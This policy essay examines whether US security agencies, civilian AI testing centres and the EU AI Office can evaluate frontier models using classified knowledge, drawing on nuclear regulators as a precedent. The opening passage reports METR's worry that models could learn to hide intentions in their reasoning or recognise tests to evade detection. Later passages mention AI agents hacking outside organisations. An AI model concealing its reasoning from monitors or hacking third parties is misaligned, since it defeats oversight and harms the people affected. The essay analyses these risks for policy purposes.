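OpenAI let METR read Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, where signs of misbehaviour may appear. METR approved of OpenAI's policy of not training the model to make this reasoning look better, since such training could teach it to hide its intentions. METR also warned that if later models show fewer signs of misbehaviour, they may only have become better at avoiding detection. METR thinks ruling this out requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release doesn't provide.

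Security agencies such as the NSA may have an advantage here because they can test a model on a real network, as US agencies did with Mythos, and a real network is probably harder to recognise as a test than a simulated one. But the NSA would still need the model's written reasoning to look for signs that it had recognised the test, and it isn't public whether any developer gives the agency that reasoning.

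### What the security agencies have

#### Staff

The NSA has employed mathematicians and hackers for decades. Tahira Mammen founded its AI Security Center in 2023 and led it for two years. Her RAND staff profile, *Tahira Nisa Mammen*, lists a master's degree in statistics and a 20-year career at the NSA in codebreaking mathematics and offensive and defensive hacking. She now works on AI security at RAND. The centre is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center (NSA press release, 2026).

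Her background would be very useful for judging a model's hacking skill, and statistics is close to machine learning. But one founder's career is weak evidence about the rest of the staff. The NSA doesn't publish how many of them have trained a large model or spent months getting one to perform well in tests.

#### Computing power

In May 2026, unnamed current and former officials said that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for chips for the spy agencies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, also reported that Congress still had to approve the money and that the administration was moving $800 million from elsewhere to get some computing power sooner. The money was for using AI in spying as well as for testing it, so the article doesn't show that the NSA spends billions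 on assessing models. A White House spokesman said the article was based on selective and unverified claims.

The request suggests that the agencies were short of what they needed. The newest versions of ChatGPT required a recent Nvidia chip that the agencies' classified networks lacked, so the CIA and the NSA had difficulty testing or using them. Mythos could also run on older chips. Even with the money, the agencies would face long delays, because their classified data centres are physically separate from commercial ones and have stricter security rules.

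This shortage is partly a result of secrecy. METR tested Sol over an ordinary connection to OpenAI's computers, so it didn't need its own chips. The NSA could do the same with public questions, but to keep its questions secret, it has to run the model on its own network and needs chips there.

Some agencies have built their own facilities for testing AI. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, set up a cluster of AI chips for experimenting with models, according to Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says*. The office uses the cluster to check models for its own work, such as assigning tasks to satellites.

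The Energy Department's weapons laboratories are better supplied with computers. They simulate nuclear explosions on some of the world's largest machines, and Livermore's El Capitan ranked as the world's fastest in November 2024. The department also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its staff have some of the skill too, since researchers at one of its laboratories used Claude to re-create attacks on a model water plant. But a large computer doesn't help testers who have no copy of the model to run on it, or whose copy refuses their questions. Outsiders don't know whether the NNSA had a version of Claude without safeguards or how hard its testers tried to get past refusals, so they can't tell how reassuring a good result would have been.

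#### Access to models

The agencies aren't guaranteed access to the models either. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in April Anthropic had given Mythos to more than 40 companies and organisations. The NSA was using it and the civilian centre was reportedly testing it, but CISA didn't have it. Two months later, President Trump told CISA to help write the secret benchmark.

In June, the same month the NSA received its new role in testing, parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 because of the government's own export controls on Anthropic. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cited an official's explanation, passed on by a journalist at *The Economist*, that the agency's red teams could use Mythos only through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The agency may still have had access to earlier versions under other arrangements. The loss was temporary,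 since the government soon lifted the controls.

DiMolfetta points out that even a model the NSA can use may stay on the developer's computers rather than the agency's. In August, the NSA's deputy director wouldn't say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model.

### The civilian institutes

The US civilian centre has far less money. The spy agencies' chip request was for about 900 times the centre's annual funding from Congress. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the UK's AISI gets. Transformer also counted half of a two-year loan, which brought the total to about $15 million, and estimated that AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Both comparisons imply that AISI gets between $80 million and $90 million a year.

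The US centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. Transformer reported that this was partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, an engineer who runs the office that oversees the centre, became acting director. In October, officials planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

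Transformer nevertheless considers the centre's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning language models. The magazine reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's public documents on their mid-2026 models listed several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by the US centre. AISI may have found more because it has a larger staff, but companies choose what to put in these documents, and the US centre may have found weaknesses that nobody published.

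AISI also has links to British intelligence. Transformer reported that the institute's interim director, appointed in September 2025, was a former chief AI officer at GCHQ. Britain therefore put someone from a security agency in charge of a civilian institute rather than moving its work to the agency.

Pay is a problem for any government agency that tests AI models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July that people with that skill can easily earn more at private companies (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). He wanted CAISI to recruit talented people for limited "tours of duty". A bill in Congress would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, but the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought CAISI would need closer to $100 million.

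### Can the agencies buy the skill?

People who trust the agencies can argue that money will solve most of this. Chips take time to install, but the agencies can get them if Congress pays. They can also hire contractors with clearances. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to act as outside assessors, and points out that several of these centres have worked on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies. Companies can also teach testers a good deal, as OpenAI did with its guide for METR. Elicitation skill may be easier to pass on than weapons secrets, since very little of it is classified.

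The opposing argument is that agencies can buy chips more easily than they can recruit experienced people. Models change every few months, and the people who know best how to get the most out of them work for the companies that make them. Many are foreigners who can't get a US clearance. Others probably avoid classified work because they couldn't publish it or discuss it with outside colleagues. Contractors have to recruit from the same small group, and a contractor with a clearance and an impressive AI portfolio may never have tested a leading model. Still, Christiano's job at the US centre shows that at least some leading researchers will work for a government.

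The NSA could provide much better evidence of its skill without revealing secrets. It could run a public model on Cybench or another open set of hacking tasks, then publish the score, how much computing it used, and how it treated cheating. If its results matched those of the best civilian testers using the same model, there would be much less reason to doubt the fourth premise as it applies to hacking. The weapons laboratories could do the same with published questions on nuclear engineering.

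## Whether civilian regulators can hold secrets: reactor security and the European AI Office

Civilian bodies may be able to learn what security agencies know, just as the agencies may be able to learn how to test AI models. The third premise of the agencies' case is that civilian bodies cannot. That premise already has exceptions, since officials gave university scientists a secret briefing on bird flu and the NNSA gave Anthropic its nuclear risk indicators. But a regulator needs secret information year after year, and must impose costly rules on companies based on it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has worked this way since the late 1970s.

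### The attack a reactor must withstand

The NRC is an independent civilian agency that licenses commercial nuclear power plants. It sets a "design basis threat", which describes the attack that a plant must be able to repel, including the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics.

The NRC collects no intelligence itself. Its threat analysts read other agencies' reports, search their secure databases and normally report to the five commissioners twice a year. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), an audit of how the NRC revised the threat after September 2001, describes how they decide whether to add a weapon or tactic:

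1. They drop anything that the threat already includes or that a foreign army would be more likely to use than terrorists.
2. They ask who has used it, how often, where, and against what kind of target. A weapon from a civil war counts for less, because attackers in the United States would find it harder to organise unnoticed.
3. If necessary, they ask the intelligence agencies for more information, and then make a recommendation.
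4. The commissioners decide.

In April 2003 this process produced an assumed threat with more attackers, more weapons and a larger vehicle bomb. The analysts had very little intelligence specific to nuclear plants, and much of their work depended more on sound judgement than on secrets. They based the number of attackers on the size of known terrorist cells worldwide, and reasoned that a larger group would be more likely to get caught. For vehicle bombs they studied past attacks, including some where the size of the bomb is public, such as the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. They relied on staff and contractors with security experience to estimate how much each attacker could carry.

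The NRC publishes only a general description of the threat, which includes several well-trained attackers, hand-carried weapons and help from an insider. Plant operators receive the details in orders, as "safeguards information", which is controlled but unclassified. Recipients need a background check and a reason to know the information. The operators had about a year to write new security plans and another six months to carry them out. The industry said its security improvements since September 2001 had cost over $1.2 billion.

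An operator can build a barrier against a bomb of a certain size without knowing why the NRC chose that size. The NRC then checks the defences by sending a professional team to stage mock attacks, usually three over three days. This test is also imperfect. At one exercise, GAO's auditors noticed a lapse that may have let the guards know what was coming.

An AI regulator could use a similar method. Analysts with clearances would describe an attacker's training, budget, equipment and time, and testers without clearances would find out how far that attacker could get with a model's help. This would work for much of biology and hacking, but less well for nuclear design, where testers also need secrets to grade the answers.

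#### What the auditors criticised

GAO called the NRC's process generally logical and well defined. Its main complaint was about changes to the analysts' recommendations. The analysts showed a draft to the nuclear industry, among others, and the industry objected that some of the weapons were too expensive to defend against. The analysts then left certain weapons out. NRC officials said they made the changes because of further study of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not because of the industry's objections. GAO didn't claim that the objections had caused the changes, but thought it looked as though the industry had influenced the threat assessment.

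The commissioners also removed two weapons that the analysts thought terrorists could plausibly use against a plant. The commissioners considered it unreasonable to expect private guards to defend against these weapons, but never set criteria for what was reasonable. Officials told GAO that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion.

Neither problem came from a civilian body's lack of access to secrets. The industry could argue over a draft that the public wasn't allowed to see. An AI company that saw a confidential threshold in advance could press for a looser one in the same way. GAO recommended that a different office collect the industry's comments, and the NRC agreed to keep its threat analysts out of that process until a later stage, according to GAO's page tracking the recommendations from *Nuclear Power Plants*.

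Congress also passed a law in 2005 requiring the NRC to consider 12 factors when it next revised the threat, including large explosive devices and attackers with detailed knowledge of a plant (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The NRC had to present a less detailed version for public comment.

A regulator with access to secrets may still disagree with the intelligence agencies about what the secrets mean. POGO's *GAO Report*, a watchdog group's account of another audit, describes the Postulated Threat, a document in which the agencies set out the danger to nuclear weapons sites and other strategic facilities. The NRC believed the document didn't apply to commercial facilities. That could be a sensible distinction or an excuse for weaker rules, and someone without access to both documents can hardly tell which.

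### Intelligence in foreign investment reviews

The Treasury, a civilian department, chairs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign takeovers of American businesses for security risks. By law, the Director of National Intelligence analyses the threat from the deals under review but has no vote on them. The other members consider how vulnerable the American business is and what harm could follow.

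CFIUS is weaker evidence than the NRC that civilian regulators can hold secrets, because its members include the defence and homeland security departments. But it shows that intelligence officials can supply one part of an assessment without making the decision.

### The European AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and require changes, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. In serious cases it can restrict a model's availability in the EU. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

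Developers can show that they comply with the act by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. For the most capable models, the code asks them to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It also asks them to write down in advance how much risk they will accept, try hard to draw out the model's capabilities when testing it, and usually bring in independent outside evaluators. They should send the AI Office a report on each model before release and tell it about serious incidents afterwards.

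Under the code, developers and their chosen evaluators do most of the testing, and the AI Office judges the results. Those results can't fill the office's gap in nuclear knowledge, because an American company may not send Restricted Data to Brussels without the US government's permission.

#### What the Office can learn about weapons

The AI Office has no weapons laboratory. The Commission's scientific service runs nuclear laboratories, but they work on safety and on detecting diverted material, not on warheads. France is the only EU country with nuclear weapons, and the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. The treaties also let a member state withhold information if it believes disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The AI Office can ask French weapons designers to grade a model's answers, but it can't require them to.

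EU law allows the AI Office to hold secrets. The Commission has its own classification levels, up to EU Top Secret, and national authorities vet the officials who need access. The Office can employ people with clearances, but it has no right to the information that would make those clearances useful. The NRC is in a stronger position because it belongs to the same national government as the agencies that supply its intelligence.

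The AI Office has hired a group of civilian organisations for three years to help with weapons risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, as the leader. SecureBio covers biological threats and SaferAI covers risk modelling. The subcontractors are GovAI, Equistamp and Nemesys Insights, which specialises in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The group will describe plausible attacks, propose thresholds, test models and brief the Commission on new developments.

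The group looks strongest in biology. SecureBio (2026) plans to adapt its existing virology test, write new ones for threats that current tests miss, and measure how human experts do on the same questions. SecureBio had earlier won a contract from the US testing centre at NIST, so the American and European civilian bodies both buy some of their expertise from it. FAR.AI's announcement mentions no weapons laboratory or classified data. The group may well face the same limits on nuclear design as OpenAI did when it tested o1 without classified data.

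The European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, the notice inviting bids, also requires the contractors to build tests that stay private to the Commission. Like DualChem, these tests can be private without being classified. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the whole programme's budget at €9.08 million. An equal split among the programme's six parts would give the weapons work about €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year.

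#### Requests for information and access to models

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to the 29th, but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, dates them to the 24th in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. The other covered safety, security and outside evaluation.

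In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. The requests concerned the summer's incidents in which the companies' AI agents hacked outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. These may be the August requests on safety, which closely match Virkkunen's description.

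Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers models that are still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but would if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Office doesn't seem to have published any weapons evaluation of its own yet. Virkkunen said the risks were mainly in cybersecurity for now but biological weapons could become a concern later, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

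So far, the EU's most visible difficulty has been getting access to the models. In April 2026, The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that only one of eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, Germany's BSI, had confirmed talks with Anthropic about Mythos Preview, and that BSI had not been able to test the model. Britain's AISI had already tested it. The White House then blocked Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to several dozen more organisations, according to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*.

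Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May, but ENISA did not get Mythos 5 until September. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) attributes the delay to months of negotiation over the terms, complicated by US restrictions on foreign access. Neither ENISA nor AISI received the newer Mythos 5.1. OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after launching it, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*.

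Even a regulator with every weapons secret in Europe couldn't have tested Mythos before September, and it would also have needed enough testers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit responsible for the new powers. The whole Office has about 125 staff, and The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* quotes critics who want far more people and technical expertise. More staff would help with elicitation and reading companies' reports, but wouldn't enable the Office to judge whether a warhead design works.

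### Channels between agencies in the United States

NIST's testing centre has closer links to people who know secrets. It runs the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts who work on AI and national security. When NIST set up the group in November 2024, its members came from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, including the NSA and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, and from the National Institutes of Health. A civilian tester could in principle ask somebody in the group whether a biology question was realistic, or whether a nuclear answer needed closer attention.

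The centre's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI gave this group more models to work with. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that experts from other agencies regularly give feedback through the taskforce. According to MeriTalk, the centre had renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the Trump administration's priorities.

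The agreements also allow classified tests, but NIST hasn't explained what information from these tests may be disclosed, so it's unclear whether a civilian assessor learns anything useful from them. A developer whose model fails might receive a full explanation, a single word or nothing.

Technical methods might make some sharing easier. In March 2026 the centre began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). In principle, a laboratory could run secret questions on a company's model without showing the company the questions or receiving a copy of the model. But somebody would still have to decide how much of the result to release.

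### What a cleared liaison can pass on

A cleared liaison is a person with a clearance who works between a security agency and a civilian body and passes on what may be shared. The liaison can often give a useful answer while keeping the reasons secret:

| What the liaison passes on | What the civilian can do with it | What is lost without the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict: "this answer is a concern" | Restrict the model or test it further | Whether a slightly different answer would also be a concern |
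| A threshold: "worry above 60%" | Judge each new model | When the threshold is out of date |
| A list of topics | Write questions or build a filter | Which topics matter most |
| A corrected question | Repair the test | Whether other questions have the same fault |

Suppose a liaison sets the threshold at 60 correct answers out of 100. The secret reason is that ten of the questions concern a step that stops most attackers, and older models that scored above 60 usually got those ten right. A new model scores 55 but answers all ten correctly. The civilian tester clears it, although anyone who knew the reason would have flagged it. The liaison therefore has to review the threshold whenever models change.

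A liaison also has to limit how many verdicts to give. If there are 243 possible designs, as in the earlier example about the hydrogen bomb, eight well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the right one, because

$$2^8 = 256 > 243$$

Reporting only a total score is safer. If a model answers 20 questions and the liaison reports that 14 answers were right, there are

$$\binom{20}{14} = 38{,}760$$

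possible sets of correct answers. The civilian learns roughly how capable the model is but not which answers to trust. This protection fails if the liaison also grades a second set that differs by one answer, since the change in the total could reveal whether that answer was right. It also makes mistakes harder to find. A tester who can't see which answers the laboratory marked wrong can't spot a badly worded question.

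### When the agency withdraws or withholds

A civilian assessor that depends on one liaison could suddenly lose its access to classified information if the government revoked that person's clearance, and American courts rarely overturn such decisions. The NRC, which has a permanent duty to regulate reactor security and gets information from several agencies, has avoided this for decades. But its independence has limits, as President Trump showed when he dismissed one of its commissioners in 2025.

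NIST's centre is more exposed because its role depends heavily on administration policy and voluntary agreements. In June 2026, officials stopped it from publishing assessments, and they didn't need to withdraw anyone's clearance to do so. Congress could give the centre a legal right to threat assessments, like the one CFIUS has. Security agencies can also lose access to AI models, as parts of the NSA did when export controls cut them off from Mythos 5.

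An agency may also leave the clearance in place and choose what to share. It might withhold a report to protect a source, or a software flaw that it wants to use itself. The liaison might not know that anything was missing. The NRC's experience suggests a partial remedy for this serious weakness. GAO's auditors asked intelligence and law enforcement officials about the threat themselves instead of relying on the NRC's account of the intelligence. Those officials had no information contradicting the NRC's reading, though they stressed how uncertain it was. An outside auditor with a clearance can catch some omissions, but only if the agency is honest with the auditor.

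The AI Office has less protection against selective sharing. No member state has to brief it, and a government that wants to help its own AI companies could share only reassuring information. Asking several governments would help, since they have different interests, but only one member state has nuclear weapons designers.

The hardest problem is defending a decision in public. GAO noted that the NRC's secrecy made it difficult to ease concerns about security at the plants. Danielle Brian, who ran POGO, told a congressional hearing that the public couldn't trust the industry and the NRC to protect it. The NRC could have answered some of this criticism without revealing secrets, because criteria for how much a private guard force should have to spend contain no information about terrorists. GAO handled its own secrets by writing a classified report for people with access and an unclassified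 one for everyone else.

Courts also limit what a regulator can do on secret grounds. In 2012, after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farm projects near a US Navy site. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but did not have to disclose the classified evidence. An American regulator can therefore rely partly on secret evidence if it discloses the rest.

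The AI Office may have to explain more. In 2013 the EU's highest court ruled for Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen over alleged links to terrorism. The court held that if the authorities withheld evidence even from the judges, it would decide the case using only what they had disclosed. That case was about sanctions on a person, but an AI company could use similar arguments against a fine or a ban.

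A regulator can avoid some of this trouble by using classified information only to decide what to test. If a liaison suggests that a model may help with a particular biological task, civilian scientists can run an experiment on a harmless proxy and base the decision on the result. The company can then examine the experiment and challenge it in court without learning why the regulator chose that task. This doesn't work for nuclear design, where the test result is itself likely to be secret.
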